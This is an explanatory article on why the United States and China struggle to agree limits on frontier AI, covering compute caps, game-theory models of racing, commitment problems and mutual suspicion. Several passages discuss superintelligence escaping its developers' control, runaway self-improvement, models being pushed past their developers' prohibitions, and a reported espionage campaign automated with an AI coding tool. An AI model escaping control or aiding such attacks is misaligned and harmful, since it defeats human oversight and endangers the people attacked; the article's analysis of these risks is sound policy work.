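# Obstacles to international agreements on AI risk: mistrust, countermeasures and slow diplomacy

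## What would be agreed, and by whom

International agreements on AI risk are commitments between states that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm across borders. They range from governments sharing their test results to proposed limits on the AI systems that anyone in their territory may build. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many also address future superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase in an official statement may refer to much less capable systems.) As of December 2026 no binding international limit on frontier AI is in force, though both the United States and China have expressed concern about the risks, according to ABC News' *As the world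 debates the risks of AI* (2026).

An agreement could address several kinds of harm from AI. A terrorist group might use a model to design a pathogen, or a criminal group might use one to break into a power grid. An AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended, in ways they can no longer stop. A military system might misread a radar track during a crisis and start a battle that nobody ordered. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add lasting authoritarian rule and deliberate war between great powers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Many AI researchers think that view is far too pessimistic. This disagreement affects what governments would want from a treaty. A government that fears terrorists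 will want to control who gets access to powerful models, while one that fears loss of control will want limits on building them at all, including by its own companies.

### Four kinds of agreement

Exchanging information is the least demanding kind of agreement. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested a new Chinese model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the best recent models. Cooperation was easy in this case because two allies were testing a third country's product. Rivals can find even safety information awkward to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including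 Jeffrey Ding's study of American help with nuclear safety to the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology required more trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive.

An agreement to report incidents goes further, since it obliges a government to disclose bad news about itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI might require governments to warn each other when a model escapes its developer's control or starts attacking foreign networks. Diplomats class both incident notices and exchanges of information as confidence-building measures. Such measures, which also include hotlines between capitals, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what anyone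 may build.

Bans on particular uses of AI limit conduct. The standard example is a prohibition on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, a subject of UN talks since 2014. Such a ban would leave civilian AI alone, which makes it easier to accept. It also makes the ban harder to check, because the software that steers a delivery drone may differ little from the software that steers an armed one. Arms control in the usual sense, meaning agreed limits between rivals on having, building, testing or using weapons, begins with bans of this kind. Verification, the gathering of evidence that the parties are keeping an agreement, also becomes a serious problem with these bans.

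The strongest kind of agreement limits the development of frontier AI itself. The usual proposal is a cap on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a version in which the NATO states and China agree to cap the compute used in any one training run. AI would still improve under the cap because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. The signatories would raise the cap once they met agreed conditions, which a new organisation would work out during a fixed initial period.

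The level of the cap determines which developers it restricts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released that July, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. By these estimates, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have blocked Grok 4 but allowed DeepSeek-R1, which used less than a twentieth of that amount.

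Finke acknowledges that the agreement would be only weakly binding. Unless the parties could switch off each other's data centres, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also recommends letting any state leave in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison. He proposes this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and signatories would need time to respond if an outsider started building one.

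Barnett and Scher go further than a cap, proposing that states first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and later use it for a worldwide halt that could last decades. They separate the two steps because they think even people who doubt the extinction risk should want the ability to stop. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. Opponents of any AI arms control give these drawbacks much more weight, and add that limits give parties that cheat an advantage over those that comply. A third camp wants only non-binding steps (talks, hotlines and shared test results), because these can begin before anyone has solved verification.

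"Arms control" may not be the right name for a compute cap. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and Hatz reports that this is why scholars mostly avoid calling the competition as a whole an arms race. A limit on frontier AI might deprive a country of new drugs and economic growth as well as military capability, so a government needs a stronger reason to sign one than to sign a limit on missiles.

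### Why the United States and China matter most

US companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to some five million Nvidia H100s. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) counts chips by where they end up instead. It estimates that the United States has received 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips that China makes itself.

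Smuggling makes these numbers less certain, but even with smuggled chips included, China appears to have less than half as much compute as Google owns. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that these made up roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a Chinese total of about two million H100-equivalents.

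The gap in model quality is smaller. Epoch combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was released in December 2025 and scored 144.6, below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April.

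Later estimates are mostly close to the same figure. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but its result is close to Epoch's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also starts from seven months and adds two, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison of a Chinese and an American model that gave six to seven months. It suggested that the lag might grow to nine as Washington cut off access to rented chips and American labs made their models harder to copy. That forecast comes from the trade press, and I would not rely on it.

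By contrast, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind after September 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. He based this on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a two-point gap can represent several months of work. Epoch's measure of the gap in months is more useful to a negotiator, who needs to know how long a lead would last.

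China's position in AI depends partly on America's, because Chinese labs learn from American releases, including by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk, drawing on this work, estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to follow. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the United States might be able to regulate without a treaty. But there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and a unilateral American rule would not limit what China builds.

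An agreed limit would be hard to make work without both the United States and China. An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the world's compute. China is the closest follower and, at the average lag, could overtake the United States in well under a year if American AI capabilities stopped advancing. Other states could join later, and Finke expects the first signatories to press them to do so. The companies that own the chips cannot sign a treaty, so each government would also have to impose the limit on its own companies.

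### What exists in December 2026

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits' declarations are not binding, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris one.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to be legally binding on states that ratify it, that is, formally accept it through a domestic act after signing. It requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defence and sets no cap on compute or capability, so even full ratification would not limit frontier AI. The United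 States signed it in 2024, but China has not.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss them. Neither can impose rules, and neither covers military AI. The United States and China have also held official bilateral talks on AI since 2024. The closest thing to a binding rule on large models is the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties such as testing on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But it is the law of one bloc, and it doesn't limit how far above the threshold developers can go.

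### Three obstacles

The first obstacle is mistrust, because a state that limits itself has to believe that its rival is doing the same. The second is countermeasures, the steps a state takes to offset a rival's real or suspected advantage, such as cutting off chip sales or preparing to sabotage a data centre. The third is slow diplomacy, because treaties tend to take years and the models they would cover change within months.

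Mistrust and countermeasures reinforce each other through what is known as the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. If Washington restricts chip exports to protect its lead, Beijing may see an attempt to hold it down, and respond by spending more on its own programme and making it more secret. Washington may then take the secrecy as proof that it was right to worry. Hatz cites historical work on the early atomic age, according to which secrecy can undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

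The same loop can block restraint at home. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports hearing in Washington that tighter export controls would put the United States far enough ahead to feel comfortable about "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development. When Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give themselves room to slow down. If no lead is ever large enough, export controls that were supposed to make restraint possible become a reason to keep postponing it.

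Rivals who distrust each other want detailed verification, which takes longer to negotiate, and a new round of export controls or retaliation can stop the talks. Meanwhile, AI keeps improving. If negotiators set a cap at the level of today's best American model, Chinese labs would reach it in about seven months, based on their average lag, quite possibly before the text was agreed. Each government knows this and has reason to keep building in case the talks fail.

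## Why states that fear the same danger may still not agree

Two governments can both believe that a race to superintelligence may end in disaster and still race, even if neither is reckless. Each has to choose without knowing what the other will do, and holding back alone may be the worst outcome for either. The American political scientist Robert Jervis used two simple games to analyse this problem in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

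### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet. We can replace the suspects with two countries, A and B, that can each hold back on frontier AI or race. Higher scores are better, and A's score comes first.

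| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race to develop AI or hold back, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

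The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off and catch a hare alone. The only change to the table is that racing alone is now worth 3 instead of 5.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

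Country A now does better by holding back if B holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and by racing if B races (2 rather than 0). Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by switching to racing alone. Mutual racing is also stable, even though both countries prefer mutual restraint. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

### How much trust restraint needs

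In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The stag hunt shows how strong that belief has to be. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. Holding back gives A a payoff of 4 if B does the same and 0 if B races, which averages 4p. Racing gives A 3 if B holds back and 2 if B races, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so A needs to think B is more than two-thirds likely to hold back.

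In general, the threshold is L / (L + G), where L is what a state loses by holding back when the other races (here 2 − 0), and G is what it gains by holding back when the other does too (here 4 − 3). If G is zero or negative, no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice. The next table keeps the scores for mutual restraint at 4 and for holding back while the other races at 0, and varies the other two.

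| Racing alone | Mutual racing | How likely the other's restraint must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | more than 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | more than 1/2 |
| 3 | −1 | any likelihood will do |
| 5 | 2 | no likelihood is enough |

If the score for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, racing protects A less against a rival that races, so A can hold back with less confidence that B will too. At −1, mutual racing is worse than losing the race, so A should hold back even if B doesn't. Verification also lowers the confidence A needs, because a state that catches cheating early loses less by having held back. If verification raises the score for being raced against from 0 to 1 in the stag hunt, the required probability that B will hold back drops from two-thirds to a half.

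Each state has to trust the other. State A may be sure that state B would like mutual restraint and still expect B to race, because B doesn't trust A. A government certain of its own good intentions can easily overlook this distrust and mistake the other side's precautions for hostility.

### Which table describes AI

People who disagree about AI agreements often disagree about these scores. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical argument for racing from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In October 2025, the institute warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and noted that the head of Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. On this view, a state scores very low if only its rival races and very high if it races alone.

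In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs implied by the case for racing, then change them one at a time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. The authors think the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage (a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals), a country's security depends on who gets it, and others are racing for it. If all four hold, the paper scores racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, mutual racing at 2 and holding back while the other races at 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

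Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs the newest systems to study, so slowing development would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

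Next they cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt the winner would get a decisive advantage. A state might need to be many generations of AI ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and rivals could steal or copy its models first. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could bring shared safety research and lower the risk of war.

Under the threshold formula, the case for restraint depends heavily on the third change. After the first, no amount of trust is enough to justify holding back. After the second, holding back does as well as racing only if the other side is certain to hold back too. The third turns the game into a stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than one-third likely to show it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores matters, so the one-third figure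 doesn't estimate how much trust Washington or Beijing needs. But even the order depends on cooperation delivering extra benefits. Someone who thinks a pause would mainly delay new medicines and economic growth would lower the 5 again, and at 3 holding back would once more, at best, only match racing.

They leave open whether a state should race if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race.

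### Three accounts of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), was the first formal model of how competition could lead AI developers to neglect safety. Each competitor chooses, on a continuous scale, how much safety to give up for speed. The danger is greatest when competitors are evenly matched, because a small cut in safety can then decide who wins. It also tends to grow with the number of competitors and with the size of the winner's advantage over the losers.

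In one model of an AI race, information about rivals can make the race more dangerous, because a developer that knows it is just behind may take safety shortcuts to get ahead. This complicates the usual case for openness between rivals, though the model covers only accidents, not wars that start from misjudgement. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes both sides of a related dispute. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a fast, transparent race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it pushes companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Knowing more about a rival could therefore reduce the risk of war while raising the risk of an accident.

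Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (first published in December 2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes a race to build it self-defeating. Rivals would have a reason to attack before anyone gained that advantage, and a system that powerful might escape its makers' control. Even a safe victory could concentrate enough power in a few hands to threaten democracy in the winning country. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their argument is strongest against people who think superintelligence would be both decisive and easy to control. A government that doubts AI will be decisive has less reason to fear a race or to want a treaty.

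Roussel and colleagues estimate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a state preferred to pause. In their model, published in May 2026, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser gets some of the benefits. Loss of control harms both states by an amount C. This harm can be much worse than total defeat by a rival, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that a catastrophe could be no worse than such a defeat.

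The formulas in the paper's appendix give two tipping points for C. The table shows them for evenly matched states under the three settings plotted in the paper. Uncertainty here means doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the higher its value, the less likely a sprint is to decide the result.

| Setting | C above which a state pauses if its rival does | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
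|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (C < 1.6, "Preemption"). Above 8.9, both pause without needing any promise from the other ("Safe Harmony"). In between, they face a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it sufficiently trusts the other to pause too. The trust they need falls steeply as C rises. At C = 2, each state must think the other is about 79% likely to pause, and at C = 5 only about 20%. A government's view of how bad the worst outcome would be can therefore matter more than its view of the other government.

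The fourth outcome, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose C is 2 and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Pausing alone cuts the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 67%, but it also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 5%, and on these numbers the leader prefers to pause. The follower prefers to race, because the leader's pause gives it a much better chance of catching up. American opponents of a pause fear this outcome. The model leaves out Chinese labs' dependence on American releases, which might reassure them.

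The model favors moratoriums in two ways. It assumes that a pause removes the risk entirely, and that one of the pausing states still reaches superintelligence and collects the prize. A halt that lasted decades without producing a safe method would give neither state that prize. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the states move once and that C is the same for both, and they acknowledge these two simplifications. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

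They argue that governments see C as rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government testing institutes since 2023. These are fair evidence of growing concern, but much weaker evidence that any government now rates loss of control as worse than defeat. Donald Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that at least one important government does not.

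### When a promise will not outlast a shift in power

In the games above, a state worries about what its rival will do now. A rival that is growing stronger may pose a harder problem, because it may not keep even a sincere promise once it has more power. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explained this in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, as a commitment problem, in which a promise would serve both sides but fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

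A small example shows how a shift in power can lead to war. In each period, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it from then on, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period. A would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, but only a 0.3 chance from the next period on, because B is growing. Fighting now therefore gives A an expected 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period, or 1.5 over three periods.

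B would like to prevent a war by making A an offer, but the most it can give today is everything, which is worth 1. In each later period, A could get only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by fighting, so B has no reason to give it more than 0.2. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 to A, slightly less than war is worth. A therefore attacks, even though both states know all the numbers and neither wants a war for its own sake.

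A promise of just over 0.25 in each later period would have been enough to keep A at peace. B would have gained by keeping that promise, getting nearly 1.5 over the three periods instead of 0.9 from the war. But once B is strong, it can keep more for itself by giving A only 0.2, and A knows this in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits a 2006 paper by Robert Powell with the standard proof that a shift in power can cause war between fully informed states.

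The example assumes that A is certain its position will worsen, that B can't slow its own growth or give away some of its future strength, and that war settles the dispute permanently. It also assumes that A values later periods as much as the present one and looks three periods ahead. Over only two periods, peace is worth up to 1.2 and war 1.0, so A would accept the deal. Peace is also worth more if A is unsure that its odds will fall. If A thinks the chance of a fall is only even, it can expect 0.35 in each later period, and peace over three periods is worth up to 1.7.

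### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

A decisive advantage would be an extreme case of such a shift. If A expects its chance in war to fall to zero when B gets superintelligence, peace can give it at most 1 today and nothing afterwards. But the example assumes modest losses from war, which doesn't fit two nuclear powers. If A's losses from fighting were 0.6 a period or more, it would gain nothing by attacking. Nuclear weapons also protect the state that falls behind, because the leader would have to destroy nearly all of them before it could dictate terms. A's incentive to attack therefore depends heavily on whether AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent.

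In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against its missiles. The attacker would have to carry out an immensely complex operation that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, keep command systems off any network, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead still could not safely invade a nuclear rival. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups to make biological and chemical weapons, or to turn societies against themselves.

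In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less confident. Analysts have suggested that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps. Rendall and colleagues think humans may be unable to judge whether it could, much as gorillas could not work out how humans might defeat them. To Fearon's point that nobody can usefully define what nobody can yet conceive of, they reply that people once found viruses hard to conceive of, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

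Their reply shows that nobody can rule out a decisive advantage, not that one is likely. If humans can't foresee what a superintelligence could do, they also can't foresee that it would find every submarine. Fearon's argument also relies less on the limits of machine intelligence than on the difficulty of succeeding almost perfectly on the first attempt. Patell and Guest, whose paper is about managing the fear of a decisive advantage, likewise say that such an advantage would require a series of demanding technical conditions.

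Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a different route to dominance, in which AI improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes an enormous one. They point out that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI. Very fast self-improvement makes that less likely, so a state would be most likely to lose control of its AI in the scenario that would give it the largest lead.

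Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack over AI. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and many leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. Leaders might still take the risk, as John F. Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States and China could also fight over Taiwan, which is already a potential flashpoint and makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

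The evidence supports Fearon's view that a nuclear deterrent would survive, at least for the kinds of AI that anyone can now describe. But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. A deliberate all-out war to stop a data centre seems unlikely. It is easier to imagine a crisis over something else in which one side attacks first because it is unsure whether its deterrent still works, or a campaign of sabotage that escalates out of control.

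The commitment problem also weakens a common argument for racing to a lead and then negotiating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead, later spend part of it on safety, and use its position to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not strike first and that Washington would still care about safety once ahead. Beijing would have to accept a promise it could not enforce from a country about to become much stronger.

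### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do to make such a promise credible. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They present restraint as being in America's own interest, because it is meant to avoid a war that would be terrible even if America won. Restraint also differs from agreeing to limit AI, because the United States could keep building it.

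Plain assurances are not very convincing, because an aggressive government would give them too. Political scientists have therefore looked for costly signals, actions that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by copying. Patell and Guest use models to test four kinds. An example with invented numbers shows the main difficulty. Suppose domination would be worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 2 if the rival attacked preventively.

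Spending money up front does not prove that a leader is restrained. A restrained leader would pay up to 2 to avoid the attack. An aggressive leader would pay up to 12, because it would avoid the attack and also get the chance to dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore be even more willing to make any payment that a restrained leader would make. Costs due later fail for the same reason if the state must pay them however it behaves.

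Tying one's hands means making a promise that would be damaging to break, for instance by giving it publicly so that voters and allies will punish a leader who breaks it. If the aggressive leader gains 10 by breaking the promise and the punishment is 3, the leader makes the promise, waits, breaks it and is still 7 better off. Only a punishment of 10 or more would deter the leader. Patell and Guest doubt that political punishments could be that large. American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a country that dominated them all.

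The most promising way for a state to reassure its rivals is to give up something valuable that it recovers by behaving well. The United States might place a large number of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The threat of losing the chips wouldn't depend on public opinion, and the United States could use them in the meantime. But a state with superintelligence might take the chips back by force, or become so rich that it hardly missed them. Congress might also never approve a deposit big enough to deter an attack.

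Patell and Guest attribute most of these failures to what they call the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions can change. Even if Beijing trusted the current president, a successor might think differently, and so might the same president with unlimited power in reach. Formal treaties face this problem too, particularly if they allow members to withdraw.

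A state could also try to make aggression impossible, instead of just discouraging it, by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country, whoever gives the order. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, and a rival that believed it completely would have nothing left to fear. Nobody can currently build one, because users regularly get AI models to do things their developers have forbidden. A rival would also have to be sure that the state had no secret unrestricted system, and that the restricted system wouldn't help design an unrestricted successor. Even an AI that refused every military request could speed up ordinary science, and its owner could turn the results into weapons.

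One near-term proposal is to combine several weaker steps. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of caution and limit the secrecy around weapons that AI helps to design. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, though this would achieve little unless it also covered covert and automated attacks. Some of these steps could backfire. For example, a new rule on AI-designed weapons might persuade a rival that such weapons were close.

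No single step would reassure a government that was certain the United States would soon be dominant and was hostile to it, but Patell and Guest think that real governments are much less certain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. Modest signals might then be enough to convince it that attacking was riskier than holding back, and they might need to last only until it caught up.

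This makes restraint more practical than it first appears from the models, though nobody has tested it on a rival that believes it is about to lose everything. Restraint also addresses only the fear of what another government would do with superintelligence. A promise about how the winner would use AI does nothing for a government that fears losing control of it altogether.

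## What Washington and Beijing suspect of each other, and their talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risks several times since 2024, and their presidents did so at three summits in 2026. Many people in each country doubt the other's motives for talking. If those doubts are justified, the two governments may be unable to build the trust that mutual restraint requires. Even exaggerated doubts could prevent an agreement that both governments would prefer to a race.

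### American suspicions

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives two reasons why Beijing might want a treaty. One is that it "intends to cheat". Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. The other is that China trails in models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

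The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes a milder position. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 shortly before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, welcomes talks but warns against signing anything, because talks can lead to limits that only the honest party obeys. Japan, for example, left the naval treaty system in 1934, after its rivals had spent years designing their fleets around the agreed limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them.

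Dodge and Hochberg illustrate what Beijing is like as a partner by citing its record on trade agreements and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to automate 80 to 90% of an attack on about 30 organisations, and got into roughly four of them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese groups were trying to steal American companies' best models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

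These are good reasons for American companies to guard their models. They are weaker evidence that China would cheat on a treaty, because Washington and Beijing have no binding agreement on AI for either to break. The Soviet Union and the United States spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still kept some of their arms treaties. Dodge and Hochberg's examples of treaty cheating are German and Soviet, and they cite no document or official statement from China that reveals a plan to cheat. China might well cheat if it expected to get away with it, but that prediction is based on incentives and would apply to other countries too.

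Any country behind in AI would gain from slowing the leader, so the claim that China would gain doesn't depend on bad faith. Trump may have had this in mind in September 2026 when he told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," though he did not make clear who "they" were. In the same remarks, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more, well above the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI estimated.

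China might gain less from a slowdown than it seems, because its labs rely partly on American releases. Beijing also has not publicly asked for a slowdown at the 2026 summits. Its statements on AI from May, September and November call for dialogue, an incident channel and human control, but do not propose a pause or a cap on compute.

### Chinese suspicions

Beijing, in turn, fears that Washington will use AI safety to hold China back. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander expect this reaction if American negotiators press China to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Almost all Chinese models are open-source, and China is counting on them to spread its technology at home and abroad. Safety researchers have reason to worry about open models, because users can remove the safeguards.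 But the United States doesn't restrict its own open models, so a demand that China restrict its models would look like an attack on a competitor.

Some American proposals would make Beijing more suspicious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He also wants safety agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the agreements, like the export controls, were meant to preserve the American lead. Dodge and Hochberg propose denying China the technology outright instead of pursuing arms control, which would confirm the suspicion.

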